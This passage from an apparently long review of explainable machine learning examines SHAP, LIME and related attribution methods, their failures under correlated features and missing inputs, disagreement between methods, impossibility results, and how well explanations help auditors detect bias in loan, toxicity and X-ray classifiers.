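The first two rows correctly show that only the bank's score uses district. Finding this out requires querying the scores for applicants who don't exist, such as a steady earner outside the district. The last row contains conditional Shapley values, which avoid such queries. Once this applicant's income or district is known, the other adds no information. Whichever is added first therefore raises the average score by 0.25 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each 0.125. District gets this credit even in the simpler score, which doesn't use it.

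Neither approach is safe in general. Conditional values would mislead someone who wants to know whether the bank uses district. The other values answer that question, but they rely on the model's scores for unrealistic cases, and a neural network's scores for those cases may be arbitrary. Accumulated local effects reduce this reliance, but not for a yes-or-no feature such as district.

### True to the model or true to the data

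Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on what the user wants to explain. The group includes Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP. They compare two definitions of the worth of a set S of known features:

- **Observational:** v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]
- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The first averages the score over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S, which gives conditional Shapley values. In the second, "do" means the analyst sets those features to the applicant's values and leaves the distribution of the other features unchanged.

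For a linear model, the interventional value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its difference from its average. If the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every feature averages 0 and every feature is 1 in the case being explained, the values are 1, 2 and 3. The observational values are the same if the features are independent. But if x₂ and x₃ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ, their observational values are 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, which both approach 2.5 as ρ approaches 1.

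Chen and colleagues show the same effect on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero, but its observational value was nonzero because it correlates with features the model uses. Including it in the explanation lowered the credit those features got.

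Two further tests each supported a different definition. In the first, a model predicted whether Lending Club borrowers would default, and simulated applicants changed their features to the average one at a time, in order of importance. Their predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In the second, the researchers used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. A biologist looking for genes to study cares about the disease rather than one particular model, which may rely on one gene from a correlated group almost arbitrarily.

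The loan result is less informative than it looks. In a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly the feature's interventional value, so ranking features by that value was almost certain to do best on this test. Still, Chen and colleagues are right that being true to the model is the better aim for most explanations of a classifier, because a refused applicant and the official who oversees the bank both want to know what that bank's model does.

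### A simulation with fifty features

In June 2026 Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff members expressing their own views, published *Explainability in machine learning*, a post that tests how much correlation between features matters. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. In one, the features were independent. In the other, most correlations were weak, with a median size of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

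One study fitted a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network to each dataset, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance. It compared the top ten features with their true ranking, which was based on the weights used to generate the data. It repeated this 500 times and measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

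Agreement was close to 1 for every method when the features were independent. When they were correlated, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some runs. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no true importance moved up.

These results give strong reason for caution about using a feature ranking to learn what causes defaults, but they are weaker evidence that the explanations misdescribed the models. Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the process that generated the data, not with what each fitted model had learned. A random forest that splits on one feature in place of a correlated one relies on the wrong feature, and a faithful explanation should show this. The simulation can't distinguish such an error in the model from an error in the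 explanation. For the linear regressions, comparing the rankings with the fitted coefficients would have distinguished the two.

### Repairs and their costs

Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and explaining each group as a whole. In the loan example, income and district together get 0.5 from both scores with the all-zero baseline, so the group's value doesn't depend on which feature the model uses. But an applicant can no longer find out whether the address mattered. With many correlated variables, choosing sensible groups can become a research task.

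Conditional sampling keeps the queries realistic, but it requires an estimate of how all the features vary together. Chen and colleagues developed a method for the easiest case, a linear model with normally distributed features, but even there the computation needed for exact values roughly doubles with each extra feature. The bank could do this computation once and then quickly explain decisions for any number of applicants. It could also estimate the values from a sample, but the estimates converge more slowly as the features become more strongly correlated. Causal versions of SHAP need a reliable diagram of which features affect which others, and few projects have one.

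Images and text have a related problem, because nobody can truly remove a patch or a word. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the network changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. LIME or SHAP would then treat those parts as evidence of a tumour.

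The researchers call this missingness bias. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far masking shifts the overall frequency of each predicted class. The divergence is zero if the frequencies stay the same, and about 0.19 if a model labels half of the intact scans healthy but 80% of the masked ones.

Their repair, MCal, leaves the model alone and corrects its outputs. If z is the list of raw class scores, the corrected scores are

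R(z) = Wz + b

MCal chooses W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the intact one. This is a convex problem, so ordinary training finds the best correction of this form. In tests on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal was often better than retraining the whole model on masked inputs, although retraining did better on the brain scans. Replacing missing parts with average values gave inconsistent results. Sridhar and colleagues also found that, after calibration, the features LIME and SHAP picked out on the brain scans better preserved the model's confidence on their own.

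MCal takes little compute, but it needs the raw class scores, which many commercial services don't return. It is also fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour itself, so the corrected model may learn to ignore a loss of real evidence. The resulting explanation describes the corrected model, so if a hospital keeps using the original, the explanation is about a slightly different classifier.

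### When methods disagree

When no correct explanation is known, a user might run several methods and trust a result they share. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about the top features, their order and their signs.

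The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires each feature to have the same position, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The last two measures compare how the two explanations order all the features, or only those that interest the user.

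Two explanations can be correct and consistent with each other yet have a low agreement score, as in the case of the refused loan applicant. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gives income 0.35, district 0.15 and debt 0.10, while SHAP gives +0.175, −0.075 and +0.05. Both rank the features in the same order by absolute value, so feature agreement and rank agreement for the top two are both 1. Sign agreement is only one half because the signs for district differ. LIME's number is the effect of living in district A, and SHAP's is the effect of this applicant living outside it.

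Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, news articles and photographs. They gave the sampling methods enough samples that little of the disagreement should be due to chance. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods tended to disagree more on a credit dataset with 20 features than on the COMPAS data, which has seven, and more still on text. For most pairs, rank agreement on the top 11 words of a news article was below 0.1.

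On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP worked on the same large patches and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001 with each other. So disagreement between methods depends partly on how finely the user divides the input.

In a follow-up study, about 25 researchers and data scientists looked at pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When they chose, they often favoured KernelSHAP, but their preference isn't evidence that its explanations were correct in those cases.

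Explanation methods that agree with each other aren't necessarily true to the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more, with the developer deciding how much. A bank could use this to avoid giving conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, and the training also changes the model.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested what explanation methods produce when no word or position carries information about the label. They trained two language models on random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. They repeated the training with ten random seeds and recorded which item each of six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, rated most important.

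The results followed patterns that varied with the method, the model and the seed. For one model, the plain gradient method strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while integrated gradients spread more evenly across the sequence but favoured full stops over commas. Some of these may be faithful, since a model can learn arbitrary patterns even from random labels. But the methods differed on the same trained model, so part of the pattern must come from the methods themselves. Kamp and colleagues found that the method whose results differed most from the others was also the most biased, which gives some support to distrusting methods that disagree with the rest.

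### A score of zero for the deciding feature

Other researchers object to Shapley values even when a single method calculates them exactly. Huang and Marques-Silva began this dispute in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They start from sufficient sets of features, which work like anchors but must guarantee the decision in every case. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. The refused loan applicant's district is sufficient by itself, and every sufficient set includes it, so district is the only relevant feature. Income and debt are irrelevant, but income still has a Shapley value of +0.125 for the yes-or-no decision.

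A more striking example comes from *Explainability is Not a Game*, by the same two researchers. A college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one for every honours student. For other students it predicts none, except that arts students get four if they come from outside a city and seven if they come from one. A second model is identical except that these two numbers are two and three. Both predict one activity for an honours student from a city who studies science, and in both, honours status alone settles this prediction. If every combination of features is equally common, her Shapley values are:

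| Feature | First model (4 and 7) | Second model (2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Honours student | 0 | 0.28 |
| From a city | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Studies science | −0.50 | −0.22 |

In the first model, honours status settles the prediction but gets a score of zero, because two effects happen to cancel out. When nothing else is known about the student, honours status lowers the expected number of activities from 1.42, the average for all students, to 1. When she is already known to study science, it raises the expected number, because other science students have none.

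The example also shows how unstable the ranking can be. The two models differ only in their predictions for arts students without honours, which do not affect this student. Yet honours status is the most important feature in one model and the least important in the other.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. In more than 99% of them, an irrelevant feature could get a nonzero score. None was as extreme as the college model, where every relevant feature gets zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist by noting that the critics use a well-established one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give examples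 with continuous features and outputs, so the problem isn't limited to small tables.

The mathematics is sound, but how damaging it is depends on what people take a score to mean. Many users read a zero as meaning that a feature is unimportant, and the critics show convincingly that this is a mistake. They don't show that the scores are wrong as a comparison with the average student. Studying science does lower her expected number of activities when nothing else is known about her. The 99% figure mostly reflects the difference between these two readings, and doesn't mean that 99% of SHAP charts would lead to a bad decision.

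The critics have since moved towards keeping Shapley's formula and changing the game. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) reports a new definition that avoids all the known failures. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, the worth of a set of features is

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

The refused loan applicant's district then gets 1, and income and debt get 0. For an approved applicant, income and district get one half each, because approval needs both. Irrelevant features always get zero. *The Explanation Game* (2025) stresses that the method only needs a way to decide whether a set of features is sufficient. However, the new scores no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the model's score, or by how much.

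For complex models, deciding whether a set is sufficient can take too long. nuSHAP, the software for the new scores, can instead check only a sample of inputs. A set then counts as sufficient if no input in the sample contradicts it, which may happen simply because no other input in the sample shares those values.

Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top features. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is fair for images of handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.00, but not for a small dataset of iris flowers, where it was 0.84. Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two tools measure different things. Speed is not a major obstacle to using nuSHAP. It took 49 seconds per explanation on the digits, compared with 281 for SHAP, although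 SHAP was faster on several small datasets.

### Impossibility theorems

Giving the deciding feature an attribution of zero is one case of a more general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, which is essentially local accuracy. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

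Even when a model has only one feature, an attribution may not show whether increasing that feature would raise the score. Suppose a bank scores people on income alone, the average score is 0.5 and one applicant scores 0.6. A complete method must account for the whole difference, so it gives income an attribution of 0.1. The attribution would be the same whether the score was rising, falling or flat around this applicant's income, as long as the scores of people with very different incomes kept the average at 0.5.

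The main theorem extends this to models with many features. Consider any two ways a model might respond to a feature near the applicant's value, such as rising and falling, and any test that uses only the attributions to tell them apart. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour in the least favourable model that has it, and specificity is the same for the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no test based on these attributions can guarantee more.

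The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the feature must be continuous, and some of the background data must lie outside the small range that interests the user. The proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

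These assumptions limit what the theorem shows. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose weights need not add up to any particular value. It also concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still usually work on the models people train. It applies only to questions about changing the input, not to how the output compares with an average.

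Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at typical performance. In a family of simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution was wrong about whether the curve was rising in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

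The tabular results are more important than the image results because they show that the problem affects ordinary trained networks, not only specially constructed models. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, and few people want to know the effect of slightly brightening one pixel.

A near-zero SHAP value can still show that a feature is safe to discard if it is averaged over a suitable set of cases. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves this for averages over an artificial population in which the features vary independently, including combinations that never occur in the data. A zero for one honours student, or a small average over real applicants only, doesn't meet this condition.

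Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly to answer questions about particular changes. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%, and the output never changes faster than the feature. Five queries at random points in that range would detect such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. If ten features can change together, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works best for someone who already suspects a particular feature.

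## Whether feature explanations reveal bias

Auditors use explanations to check features they already suspect and to look for biases they haven't thought of, while regulators may want assurance that a classifier has no bias. To confirm a suspected bias, an explanation only has to respond to one known feature. To reveal an unsuspected bias, it has to draw attention to something the auditor isn't looking for. An explanation that shows no bias could certify a classifier only if it ruled bias out.

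### Confirming a suspected bias

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of explanation methods on classifiers that label online comments as toxic or harmless. They suspected that words naming a race, gender or religion influenced these classifiers. They left out comments with slurs, because a slur is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic.

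The researchers first measured the bias directly by swapping the group that a comment mentions:

unfairness(x) = | f(x) − average of f(x′) over the other groups |

Here f is the probability of the label the classifier chose, and x′ is the same comment with another group's words swapped in. Suppose a comment about Muslims gets a toxicity probability of 0.70, and the versions about Christians and Jews get 0.55 and 0.65. The average of the other two is 0.60, so the unfairness is 0.10.

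For each explanation method, they then calculated the correlation between the size of the identity word's attribution and the unfairness of the prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two. The table shows the results for race with BERT, an older language model that the researchers trained for this task, and Qwen3-4B, a small chat model that they only prompted for a yes or no.

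| Method | Access needed | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Outputs | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion, ignoring signs | Outputs | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, length | Internals | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | Internals | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, length | Internals | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Attention | Internals | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how the output changes. Attention weights control how much the model uses each word when processing the others. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so a gradient method also produces a list for each word. The two gradient rows summarize this list differently. One takes the average, which lets positive and negative entries cancel out, and the other takes the length (the L2 norm), which does not depend on their signs.

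Occlusion, a model-agnostic method, was therefore as good as the best white-box methods on BERT and only slightly worse on Qwen. It probably helps that hiding an identity word is nearly the same experiment as swapping it. KernelSHAP had the same access to the model but did much worse. It also took less than half as long as occlusion, presumably because it made fewer queries, so some of its weakness may be sampling noise.

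A method's overall faithfulness didn't predict how well it detected bias. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking the words each method ranked highest and checking how far the prediction fell. By this measure, occlusion without signs was one of the least faithful methods on BERT, yet it had the highest correlation with unfairness. The faithfulness test covers every word in the comment, but only one or two matter to an auditor looking for racial bias.

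Even a modest correlation can help decide which predictions to check. When the researchers ranked 4,000 of Qwen's predictions by the length of the gradient for the identity word, swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 points in the top half and 0.09 points in the bottom half. Asking a language model to spot the bias worked less well. Qwen flagged only 86 of its own predictions as biased, and these were less sensitive to the group than the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399, with an average change of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others.

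However, all these methods needed a list of identity words. An auditor who has such a list can skip the explanation and swap the words, as in any paired-input test. For race, with two groups in the data, swapping takes one extra query per comment, while a full occlusion explanation takes one for every word. The list doesn't have to be complete, since detection of gender bias was almost as good when the researchers replaced a list of 222 words per gender with a few pronouns.

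### Choosing and training a fairer model

A developer might also use explanations to choose the fairest of several models. Wang and colleagues compared a standard BERT classifier with six versions trained to be less biased, and also compared four ways of prompting Qwen. They ranked the candidates by how much each relied on identity words, on average, in up to 500 validation comments, then checked this ranking against unfairness on the test set. No explanation method consistently matched the simpler method of swapping groups in the validation comments, which ranked the Qwen candidates perfectly.

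Researchers suggest that training a model to be less biased can also change the scale or pattern of its attribution scores. The same score may then mean different things in two models, although scores within one model remain comparable. A buyer comparing SHAP charts from two vendors should therefore not assume that the model with the smaller bar for race is fairer.

Explanations were more useful in training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on identity words:

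total loss = task loss + α · reliance on identity words

A larger α puts more weight on the penalty. The researchers chose α to balance accuracy and fairness on validation data. Tuning it this way consistently narrowed the gap between groups in false negative rates, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. With integrated gradients, for example, the gap for race fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But when they tuned the same method to equalise accuracy between the groups, that gap grew from 1.6 to 3.3 points, so relying less on identity words doesn't guarantee improvement on every measure of fairness.

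This use requires control over training, so it helps developers but not outside auditors. After the training, occlusion still identified biased predictions, but some white-box methods became less reliable.

In a small test of whether people can use these explanations, six annotators looked at 48 correct predictions and rated how much each seemed to depend on racial bias. The correlation between their ratings and the measured unfairness was 0.43 with unsigned occlusion, 0.40 with attention, 0.34 with ordinary occlusion and 0.25 with KernelSHAP. One gradient method was rated easiest to interpret, but its correlation was only 0.12. The annotators never rated bias without an explanation, so the test compares the methods but doesn't show how much any of them helped.

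### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations could help in a harder situation, where an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis from knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image.

The researchers planted spurious signals in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The signals were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and each appeared in training with only one class. For example, the tag appeared on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. The researchers then added the signal to new images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, and as sound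 if fewer than 10% switched for any of the signals.

They tested three types of explanation:

- **Heatmaps.** Four gradient methods, including integrated gradients, highlight the pixels that matter most.
- **Concept scores.** TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with example images.
- **Influential examples.** Influence functions rank the training images that most affected a prediction.

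All of these methods use gradients or internal activations, so none is model-agnostic. The results therefore don't directly measure LIME or KernelSHAP, but they also can't be explained by a lack of access to the model's internals.

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar. For hand X-rays, the four methods averaged between 0.65 and 0.81. With the blurred background they averaged only 0.13 to 0.21, so knowing about the signal didn't help much if it wasn't a distinct object. Heatmaps of models that didn't rely on the tag also partly highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could easily conclude that those models were faulty when they weren't.

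The engineer in the example may see only X-rays without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the heatmaps of flawed and sound models on images without the signal. For three of the methods the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But an engineer normally has no sound model for comparison, and the flawed model's heatmap would not point to a tag that isn't in the image. TCAV has a similar limitation. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal the problem.

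One possible remedy is to let software suggest the concepts by dividing each image into segments. In the researchers' tests, the software separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the images, and it didn't work for stripes or blur. LIME also uses segments, so it would probably have similar trouble with a blurred background.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals and others didn't. The table shows the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

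| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who used TCAV clearly rejected the flawed model, and only when they had been warned. The researchers conclude that the methods are ineffective against unknown signals. That is a little too strong, because even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two equally.

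These results are consistent with the husky experiment, because the snow was visible in the photographs the students saw. For similar reasons, Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible signal to examine images that contain it and to generate explanations for the class associated with that signal.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected that the similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't compare different types of explanation. They replaced the human user with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model being explained is flawed. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and tested it on the rest, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

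On images from the affected class that didn't contain the signal, the second classifier was right 84% to 90% of the time when given heatmaps and 88% to 94% when given influential examples. So explanations can contain evidence of a shortcut even when the shortcut isn't in the image. Cardozo and colleagues think people often can't see this evidence. However, their classifier had learned from 70 flawed models with the same planted signal. An auditor who doesn't know what the shortcut is has no such training examples, so the result doesn't yet give them a way to use the evidence.

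### Effects that lie outside the model

An explanation can reveal a shortcut like the hospital tag because the tag is in the model's input. Discrimination can also depend on how the features came to have their values, which no explanation of the model covers. Hansen and Loftus (2023) make this argument about partial dependence plots in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*.

They simulated 2,000 job seekers. Age and gender affect how much experience people have, whether they apply, and whether they get an interview. Experience also affects who gets an interview. A plot can mislead an auditor of this hiring process in several ways:

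- **Missing inputs.** If the model uses only experience, there is no gender curve to draw, even though experience depends on gender.
- **Indirect effects.** If gender is an input, its curve compares the same people with only gender changed. It leaves out the part of gender's effect that works through experience.
- **Opposite effects.** In the simulation, age helps one gender and hurts the other. An auditor has to plot each gender separately to see this.
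- **Missing people.** Only 23% of one gender and 63% of the other apply. A model trained on applicants can learn a different pattern from one trained on all job seekers.

Suppose a candidate's chance of an interview is 10% plus 5 percentage points for every year of experience, and men average eight years of experience while women average four. The curve for gender is flat, because changing only a candidate's gender doesn't change their chance of an interview. But men's average chance is 50% and women's is 30%, so the indirect effect through experience is 20 percentage points.

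Whether that gap is unfair depends on why women have less experience. If earlier employers refused to hire them, the model passes on past discrimination. A causal diagram can represent this, but the model's inputs and outputs can't show which diagram is right. A partial dependence curve shows a causal effect only if the other features account for every non-causal link between the feature and the outcome, a condition known as the backdoor criterion. Such links can arise when the data leave some people out. For example, if older women apply only when they have excellent references, age and references will be linked among applicants, even if they aren't in the population.

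Hansen and Loftus conclude that any model-agnostic explanation is questionable as a basis for an audit. Their examples support a narrower conclusion, because they tested only partial dependence plots and closely related methods, leaving SHAP and LIME for later work. More importantly, access to the model's internals wouldn't solve the problem. The formula in the invented example is readable, yet it doesn't show that women have less experience. Comparing interview rates would show the 20-point gap but wouldn't explain it. Their argument is therefore mainly a reason to collect data about the people affected and how they came to be in the dataset.

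### Why a low score for a protected attribute proves little

A classifier can treat groups differently even when a SHAP chart shows almost no contribution from the protected attribute, because other features can carry information about that attribute and act as proxies for it. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that a contribution of zero does indicate equal treatment when the model simply adds up features that are all independent of one another. However, independence rules out proxies, which are usually the main concern.

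Suppose again that everyone in district A belongs to one ethnic group and everyone outside it to another. If the auditor adds ethnicity as a feature, ordinary SHAP gives it a value of zero because the bank's formula doesn't use it. Yet in the loan example, half of one group get loans and nobody in the other does. Conditional Shapley values would reveal the link in this case, because they also give credit to features correlated with those the formula uses.

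Mougan and colleagues show that even conditional values can miss a difference between groups. In a version of their example, half the applicants in the first group score −2 and half score 2, while in the second group half score −1 and half score 1. Both groups average zero, so learning an applicant's group doesn't change their expected score, and once the score is known the group adds nothing. Group membership therefore gets an attribution of zero for everyone. But if the bank approves scores above 1.5, it approves half of the first group and none of the second. Conditional values for the final decision would show this difference, so the auditor has to explain the decision as well as the score.

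### Comparing explanations between groups

Mougan and colleagues propose looking at all the attributions instead of just one. Their method, the Equal Treatment Inspector, checks whether a person's explanation gives away their group:

1. Calculate the Shapley values of each person's features, leaving out the protected attribute.
2. Train a second classifier, the inspector, to predict the person's group from these values.
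3. Measure the inspector's AUC on new people. If explanations don't depend on group, it should be about 0.5.
4. If the AUC is clearly higher, explain the inspector to find out which features give the group away.

In the loan example with two ethnic groups, the attribution for district is positive for everyone inside district A and negative for everyone outside it. The inspector would have an AUC of 1 and would flag district, although the bank never uses ethnicity.

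Comparing explanations is a stricter test than comparing outcomes. Shapley values add up to a person's score minus the average score, so if two groups have the same distribution of explanations, they must also have the same distribution of scores. But groups with the same distribution of scores can have different explanations. Suppose a bank adds points for income and savings, and one group tends to have high incomes and low savings while the other has the opposite. Their total scores could have the same distribution, and so could their approval rates, but the inspector would easily tell the groups apart by their explanations.

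Ferrara (2026), who helped develop the method, argues in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that in such cases the groups face different decision logic even though the outcomes look fair. This is debatable, because the bank in the example gives everyone the same points for the same income and savings. The explanations differ because people's incomes and savings differ.

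The objection is clearest for a bank that lends on steady income alone. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other have a steady income, an inspector given only the attribution for income has an AUC of 0.60. The bank then fails the test even though it applies the same rule to everyone. The inspector can show that the features driving decisions differ between groups, but an auditor still has to judge whether the bank should use those features.

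Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a review of more than 300 publications, use a definition that avoids this problem. They compare only people who match on every relevant feature:

P( explanation | relevant features, group a ) = P( explanation | relevant features, group b )

The bank that lends on income alone now passes, because steady earners in both groups get the same explanation. The bank that uses district fails, as long as district doesn't count as relevant. But someone has to separate relevant features from proxies before the test begins. Income can be both, so the result depends on how they classify it.

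### Certifying that a classifier is unbiased

A model's owner can also manipulate its explanations to hide bias that remains in its decisions. An auditor should therefore not treat explanations that show no bias as proof that the model is unbiased, especially when the company under audit produced them or controls the model that answers the queries. Records of actual decisions, such as who got a loan, are much harder to dismiss.

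Popoola and Sheppard go further, arguing that no method that relies only on queries can certify that a model's reasoning is fair, and that auditors get "a lower bound on procedural fairness, never a certificate". Taken literally, this wording is backwards. A lower bound on fairness would mean that the model is at least as fair as the audit suggests. They argue that the model may be much less fair than it looks, so they need a lower bound on *unfairness*.

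Once a paired-input test has shown that district changes a loan decision, further tests may reveal other problems, but they can't overturn that finding. An alarming explanation doesn't offer the same guarantee, because it can overstate unfairness as well as understate it. Heatmaps highlighted the hospital tag in models that didn't rely on it, and the inspector would flag a bank that lends on income alone.

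Outside methods can certify some models. Popoola and Sheppard prove that for any explanation method based on queries, there is some fair model and some unfair model that it can't tell apart, but their proof relies on a difference between the inputs the auditor queries and the inputs on which the model makes real decisions. An auditor can rule out such a difference for the loan classifier by testing every possible applicant, provided that the answers come from the classifier in use. The proof still applies to classifiers with many features, but it concerns the worst case and doesn't estimate how often real audits fail. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that the earlier research they build on constructed particular examples and did not prove a universal impossibility. Like the impossibility theorems for feature attribution, their result is a good reason not to offer a guarantee, but it doesn't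 justify ignoring what an audit finds.

Explanations made in good faith may also be least reliable for the people auditors worry about most. The review cites research on healthcare predictions in which LIME and SHAP were less faithful and less stable for minority patients. The researchers attributed this to how few of these patients were in the training data.

Small groups are a problem for outcome tests too. Ferrara criticises auditors who calculate a single figure and compare it with a fixed threshold, such as the four-fifths rule's requirement that one group's approval rate be at least 80% of another's. Suppose a bank approves half of all applicants regardless of group, and an auditor looks at 50 people from each of two groups. Chance alone would make the bank fail the rule roughly a quarter of the time. In a very large sample, a bank can pass even when a real difference in approval rates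 is beyond doubt.

Ferrara's alternative is a statistical test that adapts to group size and identifies cases with too little data to judge. An auditor can then certify that the gap in outcomes is probably smaller than a stated size, but not that there is no bias. When approval rates are near 50%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 50 people in each group and about 2 with 5,000. These figures cover only the groups the auditor compared, and combining attributes such as race, sex and age quickly leaves too few people in each group for a useful answer.

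## Whether explanations help people oversee and correct a classifier

An explanation can reveal a bias and still change nothing if the reader misunderstands it, ignores it or has no power to act. It gives people more control only if it lets them do something they couldn't otherwise do. The LIME experiments suggested that explanations help people repair a classifier, but they had no comparison group that worked without explanations. Later studies have been less encouraging.

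### Two early studies

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a dataset of people's incomes and a trained model, with six common problems to find. Six people used an additive model and its charts, and five used SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. For one problem, the researchers had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might do. This made predicted income jump at 38, which only four people questioned. One of the others didn't know why 38 mattered, but accepted it because "the explanation clearly shows it". On average, people found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

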